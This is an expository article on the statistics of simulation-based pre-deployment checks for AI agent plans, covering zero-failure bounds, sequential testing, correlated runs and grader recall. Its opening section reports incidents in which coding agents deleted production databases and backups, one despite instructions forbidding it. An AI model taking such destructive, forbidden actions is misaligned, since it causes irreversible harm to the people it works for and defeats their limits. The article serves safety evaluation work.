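# Statistical limits of simulation-based pre-deployment checks for AI agent plans

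## What a simulated check is and what claim it is meant to support

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a terminal, a browser, a database or a robot body. Before acting, it proposes a plan, which may be a fixed sequence of actions or a rule for choosing each action based on what has happened so far. In a simulated check, a developer runs the plan in simulation before it is executed for real, and blocks it if a harmful outcome appears. Deleting a simulated database does no real damage, and the developer can repeat the simulation thousands of times. But some harms are so rare that even thousands of runs would probably not produce one.

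AI agents have caused harms worth checking for. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The AI Incident Database reports that the agent had been working on a task in the staging environment, a test copy kept separate from live data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites an earlier case in which an assistant from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it.

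A mathematical proof that a plan cannot do such things would be better than any number of simulations. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety properties of agents' plans, and found no system that gives formally grounded guarantees for a whole task. Simulation provides statistical evidence where proof is missing.

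### One check from start to finish

For example, a software company might keep a separate customer database for each of its business clients. Its agent proposes a plan for purging stale records: find customers with no activity for three years, copy their records to an archive, delete the originals from the live database and compare the counts. The company expects to run the plan 10,000 times a year across all its clients. It fears permanently losing the records of customers who are still active.

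The check begins with a starting state, say one client's database as it might stand on one day. The simulator loads that state, the plan issues its first command, the simulator returns a response, and the exchange continues until the plan ends. One such execution is a run. A grader, which may be a person, a rule or another model, then labels the run harmful or harmless. Here a short script that compares the live records before and after the run would be enough. The company repeats this from other starting states. It blocks the plan if any run ends in a loss and otherwise lets it go ahead. In this example the company made 3,000 runs and saw no loss.

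The harm rate is the probability that one run of a plan ends in the defined harmful outcome. A plan's harm rate in simulation can differ from its harm rate in real execution, and the check estimates only the simulated rate.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) checks every action of a computer-using agent separately. A model predicts the consequences of each candidate action and lists the safety policies they would violate, and a rule turns the list into a risk score. The agent may execute a candidate only if its score is at or below a threshold. If no candidate qualifies, the agent receives an explanation and proposes again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

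*Pro2Guard* (Wang et al., 2025) intervenes when an agent's estimated probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. It bases this estimate on how often the agent moves from one abstract state to another in recorded runs. In the paper's example, a household robot starts its task with a 0.04 chance of ending with a fork inside a running microwave. Once the fork is in the microwave, the chance is 0.34, so a limit of 0.05 stops the robot there.

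### Four kinds of simulation

The most direct kind of simulated check uses a copy of the real software in an isolated environment. The security framework *AgentCanary* (2026) runs each test in a temporary container, a sealed-off computing environment, and records the processes, file changes and network connections that follow each tool call. The grader can then judge the state of the system instead of relying on the agent's account. *SeClaw* (2026), a similar framework, destroys the container after each run so that nothing left over affects the next.

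A simulated check must be isolated from live systems. Developers who use the database toolkit Prisma rehearse changes against a disposable "shadow" database, which the software wipes at the start of every run. Prisma warns that entering a real database's address in the shadow database field will therefore erase the real database. The AI Incident Database's *Prisma* entry includes a developer's July 2026 report that a coding agent reset a live database during work with this toolkit.

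A quicker kind of simulated check has a language model imitate the tools. In ToolEmu, an early system described in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), GPT-4 produced the responses of 311 tools, which cut the time needed from about eight hours to about 15 minutes. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu flagged to be real risks. *SafeAgent* (2025) adds an adversarial simulator, in which the model receives a description of what could go wrong in the task and invents tool results that might cause it, such as an email with a phishing link.

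A world model is a learned model that predicts how the environment will respond to an action. SafePred's is a language model that describes the immediate change on the screen and the likely effect on the rest of the task. It does not predict the intermediate steps, because Chen and colleagues consider long step-by-step forecasts unreliable.

Replay starts from situations that have already occurred. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers take recent conversations, remove the older model's answer and have the candidate model write a new one. For coding agents, they combine replay with imitation by having a second language model simulate the tools, since calls to live systems would be hard to reproduce and potentially dangerous. How closely any of these simulators matches reality is a separate question. *EnvSimBench* (2026) is a benchmark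 that tests the simulator instead of the agent.

### Why runs of the same plan differ

Two runs of one plan can differ because they face different situations, such as another client's database, another date, or a half-finished import. The environment can also respond differently, as when a query times out or another process writes to the table midway. The agent itself varies too, because a language model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) and usually draws one at random. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace how one different token can lead to a different tool call, then a different observation, then a different course of action. A tester who controls the computing environment can reproduce the draw by fixing the random seed, but, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, this cannot stop a database row from changing or a query from timing out.

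*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation in 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software repair tasks. Identical set-ups gave different scores even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely token. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, but only 15.5% in all of five attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.5% of them all five times. Most of those consistent successes therefore reflect differences between tasks rather than chance, since the agent could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

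Rare harms may well have the same structure. A purge plan that is slightly dangerous everywhere seems less likely than one that works on nearly every database and fails on a few with some peculiarity. It therefore matters what the company varies between runs. If all 3,000 runs start from one snapshot of one database, they sample the agent's choices and perhaps the environment's responses, but only in one situation. If the plan is also a fixed script and the simulated database always responds the same way, all 3,000 runs are identical.

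### The operating distribution

A harm rate is an average over situations, so it has no value until someone states how often each situation occurs. The operating distribution is the mix of tasks, starting states and environment responses that the plan will meet in real use. Reliability engineers call it the operational profile. Suppose situations fall into K kinds, that kind k makes up a share w_k of real runs, and that the plan causes harm in a fraction p_k of the runs of that kind. The harm rate p is then

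p = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + … + w_K p_K.

Suppose the purge plan treats a blank "last active" date as a very old one. Blank dates occur only after a client has imported records from another system, and on such a database the plan destroys live records in one run out of 50. If one run in 1,000 is on a freshly imported database, the harm rate is 0.001 × 0.02, or 1 in 50,000, and the company can expect one loss every five years. If one run in 100 is on such a database, the same plan with the same fault has a harm rate of 1 in 5,000, and the company can expect two losses a year.

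Zhao (2026) argues in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that the same model can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Zhao cites two reading-comprehension test sets on which GPT-4o scored 90.9% and 55.2%. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the easier set and 10% the harder one, about 87% of the answers would be correct. A user with the opposite mix would get about 59% correct.

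The shares w_k usually come from records of past use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides the possible inputs into kinds that differ in difficulty and estimates their shares from a usage log. It uses a range of prior assumptions because a short log has too little data to justify a single one. Short logs are least reliable for estimating the shares of rare kinds, which are the ones that matter here. A log of 200 past purges would contain no fresh import 82% of the time if the true share were 1 in 1,000, and 13% of the time if it were 1 in 100.

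A tester can also draw starting states from the wrong population. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the benchmark includes only a selection of those questions. Similarly, 3,000 runs on 30 hand-picked databases measure the plan's behaviour on those databases, and applying the result to all the company's clients needs separate justification.

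Hand-picking cases is appropriate for what Zhao calls debug testing, in which the tester looks for hard and suspicious cases to find faults and remove them. Acceptance testing, in his terms, treats the system as if it were already deployed and asks how often it will fail. The number of faults is a poor guide to that frequency. In a classic study of nine large IBM software products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. In Zhao's illustrative calculation, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. An adversarial simulator like SafeAgent's is good at finding faults, but its results are poor evidence of a harm rate unless the tester corrects for how much more often it produces dangerous situations than real use does.

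### Stating the claim

The company has to define the harm before counting it. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the cloud provider restored PocketOS's data days after the deletion, apparently in full. Whether the agent caused an "irreversible loss" therefore depends on whether the provider's help counts. A workable definition for the purge is that, when the run ends, at least one live record is missing both from the database and from every backup that the company can restore by itself. PocketOS suffered the harm under this definition, and a grader can apply it to the final state of a simulated run without waiting to see whether someone else recovers the data.

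The unit for measuring failure depends on how a system operates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes systems that respond to separate demands from systems in continuous operation. A failure probability per demand suits the first kind, and a failure rate over time suits the second. Rabanser and colleagues cite an example of such a rate, the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The purge runs as separate executions, so the run is its natural unit.

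Rates in different units can't be compared directly. If a run has 40 commands with equal and independent risks, a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 per run is about 1 in 400,000 per command. OpenAI states its rates per message and does not expect its replay method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Reading that limit as a rate per conversation or per agent run would give the wrong idea of how rare a behaviour the method can measure.

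The tolerated rate is the highest real harm rate at which the company would accept execution, and it depends on the number of real runs. With M real runs a year and a harm rate p, the expected number of harms a year is M × p. The company will tolerate an average of one irreversible loss a year, so p may be at most 1/10,000. A limit that looks strict for a single run can be lax at this scale. For example, the 0.05 limit used to stop the robot with the fork would allow an average of 500 losses a year here.

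An average of one loss a year is not a promise of at most one. If runs are independent, each escapes harm with probability 1 − p and all M escape it with probability (1 − p)^M, so the probability of at least one harm in M runs is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

The formula applies to a year of real runs and to a batch of simulated ones, as long as the harm rate is the same in both.

| Harm rate per run | Expected losses in 10,000 real runs | Chance of at least one loss in 10,000 real runs | Chance of at least one loss in 3,000 simulated runs |
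|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.3% |

At exactly the tolerated rate, 63% of years have at least one loss, and about 26% have two or more. To have at most one loss in 95% of years, a company would need a harm rate of about 1 in 28,000. To have none in 95% of years, it would need about 1 in 195,000. The example uses the average, and so 1 in 10,000, but whoever bears the loss should make this choice, which can change the standard of evidence almost twentyfold.

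The formula fails when harms share a cause. Suppose the purge plan is harmless except after a certain change to the database software. The change happens in one year out of 100, and in that year 100 of the 10,000 runs destroy live records. The long-run average is still one loss a year, because expected losses add up whether or not the events are connected. But 99 years in 100 pass without any loss, and the other year has 100. The same problem affects testing. If the company makes all 3,000 simulated runs on the current version of the database software, it has 3,000 observations of the agent but only one of the software version. Zhao similarly warns that 2,000 connected responses can provide far less information than 2,000 independent trials.

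The company can now state its claim: for purges drawn from the stated mix of client databases, the real probability that a run destroys live records that the company cannot restore is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Zhao gives a sample claim of the same form for a customer-support model, where the operator accepts a version only if the 95% upper bound on the probability of a severe failure per billing-dispute conversation is below 2.5%.

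### What an upper bound means

An upper bound is the largest harm rate that the data do not rule out at the stated confidence. If the true harm rate were 1 in 100, 3,000 runs would practically never all be clean, so a clean record rules that rate out. If it were 1 in 10,000, they would all be clean 74% of the time, so a clean record gives little reason to think the rate is any lower. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which all the runs would be clean just 5% of the time. For 3,000 independent clean runs, it is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the tolerated rate. The company therefore cannot make its claim, even though the purge plan passed its check.

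The bound's 95% confidence level describes the method. If testers applied the method to many plans, the bound would be lower than a plan's true simulated harm rate in at most 5% of the tests. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the plan's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000. Zhao makes the same distinction between a failure probability, which describes the system, and confidence in a bound, which describes the assessment.

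The two readings can differ greatly. Suppose a careful team submits 1,000 plans, of which 900 can never cause a loss and 100 cause one in 1 run out of 1,000. If passing the check requires 3,000 runs without a loss, all the harmless plans pass and so do about 5 of the dangerous ones, so about 1 in 180 passing plans is dangerous. A careless team submits 100 harmless plans and 900 dangerous ones. About 45 of its dangerous plans pass, and nearly a third of its passing plans are dangerous. Every passing plan from either team has the same 3,000 clean runs and the same upper bound. Getting from that bound to the probability that a particular plan is safe requires some idea of how common dangerous plans were before the test.

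## How many clean simulated runs support which harm rate

### The bound from a clean record

The bound of about 1 in 1,000 for the purge plan comes from a short calculation. If the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances in any other, n runs at a harm rate of p are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

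With n = 3,000, p is 0.000998, which in real use would mean about ten losses a year.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which can be worked out without a calculator. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 is for 95% confidence, and it becomes 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies, uses the 90% version, under which about 45 clean episodes of a simulated robot support a failure rate of at most 5%.

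The rule also gives the number of clean runs needed to support a given harm rate. For a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the company needs 29,956 clean runs, ten times as many as it made. The stricter standards it could have chosen require more. Having at most one loss a year in 95% of years requires a harm rate of about 1 in 28,000, which takes about 84,000 clean runs to support. Having no losses in 95% of years takes about 584,000 clean runs. The number of runs needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the harm, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives a figure of three billion clean executions for a failure rate of 1 in a billion.

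### When some runs end in harm

If k of the n runs end in harm, the same reasoning gives the Clopper-Pearson bound, the highest harm rate at which the chance of k or fewer harms is at least 5%. When k = 0, this is the formula above. One loss in 3,000 runs would raise the company's bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 47,400 runs if one ended in a loss, 63,000 if two did and 77,500 if three did.

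The company has to choose the number of runs, and the number of losses it will allow, before it starts. Suppose it plans 29,956 runs, sees a loss, extends the test to 47,400, sees another and extends it to 63,000. A plan with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing at 29,956 runs, but about a 9% chance of passing at one of the three points. Extending the test this way therefore lowers the confidence level from 95% to about 91%.

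Some common formulas for confidence intervals work badly when no run causes harm. The textbook interval adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard deviation, which is zero if every run has the same outcome. The interval then has zero width, as D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, so 3,000 clean runs would appear to prove the plan harmless. They use the Wilson interval instead, which avoids this problem but does not guarantee its stated confidence level. For 3,000 clean runs, the one-sided 95% Wilson bound is about 1 in 1,110, which makes the plan look slightly safer than the exact bound of 1 in 1,000 does.

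### How often a dangerous plan passes

A company that runs many checks also needs to know how often its test lets a dangerous plan through. If a plan passes by having no loss in n runs, that rate is again (1 − p)^n, where p is the plan's probability of a loss in each run.

| Harm rate per run | Chance of passing 3,000 runs | Chance of passing 29,956 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | under 0.1% |
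| 5 in 10,000 | 22% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 86% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 74% |

A plan that destroys live records at five times the rate the company tolerates still has more than a one in five chance of passing 3,000 simulated runs. A plan at exactly the tolerated rate has a 74% chance of passing, and a plan at half that rate has an 86% chance, so a pass does very little to distinguish them. Kaur shows that telling such plans apart gets harder as the harm gets rarer, because a clean result becomes nearly certain whichever rate is true.

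Kaur also calculated the chance of a false pass for eight widely used sets of safety test prompts. The largest has 2,100 prompts, far more than the 299 clean trials needed to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% for a model that causes harm once in 100 responses. But a model that causes harm once in 1,000 responses would answer all 2,100 prompts without harm 12% of the time, and one that causes harm once in 10,000 responses would do so 81% of the time.

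The right-hand column of the table shows the drawback of the longer test, which is that it blocks more plans that meet the company's safety requirement. A plan with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 is ten times safer than required, but the company blocks it 26% of the time because at least one of the 29,956 runs ends in a loss. The company blocks a plan that is twice as safe as required 78% of the time.

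Choosing the safer of two plans takes far more runs than bounding the harm rate of one. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%. The same formula gives about 371,000 runs per plan to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 20,000 from 1 in 10,000. Comparing common outcomes can also take many runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) studied agents recovering from failures, where the success rates of alternative actions typically differ by 5 to 10 percentage points, and concluded that certifying the best action would take hundreds or thousands of executions of each.

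### Acceptance sampling and sequential tests

Manufacturers use acceptance sampling to decide whether to accept a batch after inspecting only a few parts. The method limits the chance of accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one. *Probabilistic Plan Verification through Acceptance Sampling* (Younes and Musliner, 2002) applies it to plans for automatic control systems. A planner proposes a plan, a simulator generates possible executions of it, and the planner must revise the plan if it fails the test.

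The tester first chooses a harm rate p0 low enough that blocking the plan would be a mistake, and a harm rate p1 high enough that accepting it would be. The tester then sets α, the acceptable chance of blocking a plan at p0, and β, the acceptable chance of accepting a plan at p1. If the true rate lies between p0 and p1, either result is acceptable. With a single limit instead of this gap, α and β could not both be small, because no practical number of runs can separate a plan just below the limit from one just above it.

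A test with these properties can use a fixed number of runs. Younes and Musliner instead used the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and which lets the tester look at the results after every run. Suppose f of the first n runs have ended in harm. The tester calculates how probable this record is if the harm rate is p1, and divides by how probable it is if the rate is p0:

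ratio = [p1^f × (1 − p1)^(n − f)] / [p0^f × (1 − p0)^(n − f)].

If the ratio has risen to (1 − β)/α, the tester blocks the plan. If it has fallen to β/(1 − α), the tester accepts the plan. Otherwise the tester makes another run. It is easier to keep a running score equal to the logarithm of the ratio. The score starts at zero, each harmful run adds ln(p1/p0), and each clean run subtracts ln((1 − p0)/(1 − p1)).

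In Younes and Musliner's example, an unmanned aircraft takes evasive action when radar threatens it. A run fails if something hits the aircraft within 200 time units. They set p0 at 4%, p1 at 6% and both risks at 5%, so a failure adds 0.405 to the score, a clean run subtracts 0.021, and the test ends when the score reaches plus or minus 2.94. After 201 simulated flights with 3 failures, the score crossed the lower limit and they accepted the plan. A test of fixed length with the same risks would have needed about 1,270 flights. The saving is smaller for a plan whose true failure rate is near 5%, which would need about 1,000 flights on average. Wald proved that the test always ends eventually, but no number of runs is guaranteed to be enough, so a tester may want to set a maximum. Younes and Musliner show that a maximum of three times the largest expected number of runs leaves the two risks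 practically unchanged.

For the purge plan, p1 should be the tolerated rate of 1 in 10,000. The company might choose 1 in 100,000 for p0, and 5% for both risks. A loss then adds 2.303 to the score and a clean run subtracts 0.00009, so it takes about 25,600 clean runs to make up for one loss. The limits are again plus or minus 2.94, which gives this stopping rule:

| Losses so far | Block the plan if the latest loss came within | Accept the plan at |
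|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no loss yet) | 32,700 runs |
| 1 | (never on one loss) | 58,300 runs |
| 2 | the first 18,500 runs | 83,900 runs |
| 3 | the first 44,000 runs | 109,500 runs |

After 3,000 clean runs the score is −0.27, so the company would have to continue. The sequential test cannot accept any plan sooner than the zero-loss test does, but it blocks bad plans early and does not reject a good one for a single unlucky run. On average it takes about 25,000 runs for a plan with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and about 42,000 for a plan with a rate of 1 in 100,000. A fixed test with the same risks would need about 63,000 runs and would allow two losses.

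*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same method to check whether a change to an agent has made it worse. It estimates that distinguishing a 90% pass rate from 80% takes 109 runs in a fixed-size test, but an average of 52 in a sequential test if the agent still passes 90% of the time. Other stopping rules, such as those in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), start from a prior belief about the rate.

### Which harm rates are within reach

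Thirty thousand runs may be practical. If one simulated purge takes a minute, a hundred machines can complete 29,956 runs in five hours. Two classic studies reached much more pessimistic conclusions because they considered rarer failures and slower tests.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft control and similar systems, which might be required to have a failure probability of 1 in a billion over a ten-hour mission. A system that only just met this requirement would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

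They also considered whether testers could extrapolate from how software improves as programmers remove its faults. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years of testing.

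Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a system receives an input only once a month, and a tester can try one every tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from more than a million years to 16 days. They thought this was of little use for real-time control, where inputs arrive many times a second and systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one. But many agent plans fit this exception. The company runs a purge about once every 53 minutes, can simulate one much faster than that, and tolerates a failure rate far above 1 in a billion.

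Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel on real roads to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock used the same zero-failure formula, with miles in place of runs, and found that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. But driverless cars will not be perfect, and if some deaths occur, the fleet has to drive further. It would need 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years, to estimate a death rate close to the human one to within 20%. If the cars' death rate were 20% below the human one, the fleet would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance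 of showing that they are safer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the zero-failure test for injuries takes only 3.9 million miles, which the same fleet could drive in two months.

These figures assume that the miles are the only evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system safety mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a car without other reasons to be confident in it, but agrees that strong claims are still hard to prove.

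Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation as one way around the problem. Simulation makes it practical to do enough runs to support a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, so the difficulty for the purge plan becomes judging how much evidence each run provides, rather than doing enough runs.

### Two assumptions behind the bound

In *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024) treat the simulator as a random number generator that produces a success or failure on each run, and derive a bound analogous to the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound. If a tester accepts a policy only when the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is below a set limit, a policy whose true failure rate is above that limit has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. This holds however complex the robot is, and whether the policy comes from a control engineer, reinforcement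 learning or a language model.

It assumes that the simulator exactly represents real execution, including the uncertainty about starting conditions. It also assumes that the runs are independent and identically distributed, so earlier runs don't affect later ones and the setup stays the same throughout. Vincent and colleagues write that neither assumption will ever hold exactly. They provide a correction for an inexact simulator, which a later section covers. The company has more control over independence, because it decides which situations to simulate.

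### Runs that share a scenario

Suppose the company made its 3,000 runs by picking 60 client databases, or scenarios, and running the plan 50 times on each. If the plan always destroys live records on one database in 5,000, its harm rate is 1 in 5,000, twice the tolerated rate. A check on 3,000 different databases misses the fault 55% of the time, but a check on 60 misses it 99% of the time, because the 49 repeat runs on each harmless database give no information about the others.

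The information that repeated runs on a database add depends on the within-scenario correlation, usually written ρ. It is 0 if two runs on the same database are no more alike than runs on different databases, and 1 if all the runs on a database have the same outcome. When a plan is dangerous in only a few scenarios and harmless elsewhere, ρ is roughly the chance that a run in one of the dangerous scenarios causes harm.

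Survey statisticians account for correlated observations by dividing the sample size by a "design effect". For m runs per scenario, this is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 50 runs per scenario and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 278 independent ones. The zero-failure formula then gives an approximate upper bound of 1.1%, or more than 100 losses a year. If ρ is 1, the effective number of runs is 60 and the bound is 4.9%.

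Kaur warns that using an effective number of runs this way is only a rule of thumb, because the design effect describes how much an average varies and the effective number is not a real count of trials. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the harm rate varies smoothly between scenarios according to a beta distribution. For 60 scenarios, 50 clean runs each and ρ = 0.2, that model gives a bound of about 0.46%. But if scenarios are either harmless or dangerous, with nothing in between, the same correlation gives about 1.0%, close to the rule of thumb. The bound therefore depends on how the danger is spread across scenarios as well as on ρ. All these bounds are well above the 0.1% the company would get by treating its runs as independent.

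AI evaluations often have this structure. Kaur cites the documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the document doesn't report how many of those responses were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate an interval for the harm rate per prompt but not per response, although users receive responses. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training, had 670 responses to 52 prompts. It bases its interval on the 52 prompts because one based on all 670 responses would be "pseudoreplicated by construction".

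For agents that operate a computer through its screen, D'Oro and colleagues found that treating tasks as independent can make a nominal 95% interval miss the true success rate more than half the time. They also found that in an unchanging test environment, a small script can score well by replaying recorded clicks without looking at the screen. The script scored 71.1% on OSWorld, a well-known test of computer use, while the frontier model that had produced the recordings scored 70.6%. On a new test that varied the data, appearance and starting screen, the model scored 45.7% and the script 6.9%.

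### Why a clean record cannot reveal the correlation

Normally a tester can estimate the correlation from the results. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question and split the variation in outcomes into variation between questions and variation between attempts at the same question. The correlation is the share of the total variation that lies between questions.

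A clean sample has no variation to split, because every run on every database has the same outcome. Both parts are therefore zero, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The same 3,000 clean runs could occur with a correlation of 0 or 1.

A clustered bootstrap, the usual remedy for correlated data, doesn't help either. It repeatedly draws whole scenarios at random from the sample and measures how much the result changes. If every scenario is clean, so is every redrawn sample, and the interval runs from zero to zero. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical tasks, reports that one agent got 20 out of 20 decisions right. The bootstrap interval therefore had no width, while the exact 95% lower bound, which ignores clustering, was a success rate of 86%.

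The company therefore has to assume a correlation or borrow one from other data. Mustahsan and colleagues measured values between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from several documents. With the GAIA range, 50 runs on each of 60 databases would be equivalent to between 77 and 189 independent runs, and the rule-of-thumb bound would lie between 1.6% and 3.8%. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also points to strong dependence. Across about 80,000 agent runs, a ranking based only on how hard each task was for a model rated a failed run riskier than a successful one about 95% of the time.

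Correlation is sometimes small. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured design effects of only 1.00 to 1.16 in tests of multi-agent systems, but those tests used 6,000 separate missions instead of repeating a few. All these figures concern ordinary success and failure, and rare harms could depend more heavily on the scenario.

The better solution is to avoid repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues give the variance of an average over S scenarios with R runs each as

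(variance between scenarios)/S + (variance within scenarios)/(S × R).

For a fixed total of S × R runs, the first term shrinks as S grows and the second stays the same. In their example with 400 runs, trying 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than trying 10 questions 40 times each. If the company can draw 3,000 databases independently from the operating distribution and run the plan once on each, it doesn't need to know ρ. Repeating a scenario is worthwhile only when the company has run out of new ones or wants to know how consistently the plan behaves in that scenario.

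Runs with different scenarios are not separate trials if the tester chooses each scenario in response to the last result. Kaur counts a hundred probes as one trial when an expert adjusts each probe to the model's previous answer. A second trial requires repeating the whole procedure from the start with nothing carried over.

### Combining stages and safeguards

Testers sometimes check the stages of a task separately instead of running it from start to finish. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study this approach for testing whether an agent can complete a dangerous task by passing a series of milestones. In their example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use before these results no longer support, with 97.5% confidence, the claim that the chance of it completing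 the task is at most 1 in 100.

The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed. If the agent has a small chance p of passing each of k milestones, its chance of finishing within B attempts is about B × p^k when failures erase its progress and (B × p)^k/k! when they do not. So a tester who multiplies the results for separate stages must know whether failed attempts erase progress. Even then, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues have to assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the prepared state in the test.

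Failure rates can also be multiplied when a plan has a safeguard, but only if the failures are independent. The company would lose live records only if the purge wrongly deleted them and the backups also failed. If 3,000 clean tests of each part supported a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000, and the failures were independent, the chance of both would be at most about 1 in a million. Showing that directly would take three million clean runs.

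Butler and Finelli examined the same argument for aircraft software, where designers hoped that several separately written programs would rarely fail together. They describe two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the designers would keep believing a rate a thousand times too low. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were much more common than independence predicted.

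An agent's deletion of data and the loss of the backups can easily have a common cause. At PocketOS, the agent deleted the production database and all its backups in the same nine seconds. To support its claim about irreversible loss, the company has to simulate the purge and recovery together and count the runs in which both fail.

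## Allowing for mistakes in judging the simulated outcomes

A run counts as clean if the grader reports no harm, but harm may still have occurred. Suppose the company's script compares the drop in the live database's record count with the number of records the plan archived. If a purge deletes one active customer's record while a half-finished import duplicates another customer's record, the two numbers match and the script labels the run harmless.

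### Dividing by recall

Recall is the share of harmful runs that the grader catches. If recall is s and the simulated harm rate is p, a run is both harmful and flagged with probability s × p. When the grader flags none of 3,000 runs, the zero-failure formula limits the rate of flagged runs to about 1 in 1,000. Therefore s × p is at most 0.001, and

p ≤ (upper bound on the rate of flagged runs) / s.

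With a recall of 0.6, the bound on the purge plan's harm rate rises from 1.0 to 1.7 in 1,000. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 49,900 clean runs instead of 29,956. False alarms do not weaken this bound, because they could only have added flags, and no runs were flagged.

The company needs to know the grader's recall for the harms that this plan might cause. If the plan has one fault and the grader always overlooks its effects, s is zero and no number of clean runs gives a bound. This can happen even when the grader's recall averages 0.6 over many kinds of harm.

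Recall is also an estimate. Suppose the company has ten runs it knows are harmful, and the grader catches six. To keep 95% confidence overall, the company can split the 5% risk of error equally between recall and the rate of flagged runs. Recall could then be as low as 0.26, and the upper bound on the harm rate is 4.7 in 1,000. If the grader had caught 60 out of 100, the upper bound would be 2.5 in 1,000.

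### When most flags are false

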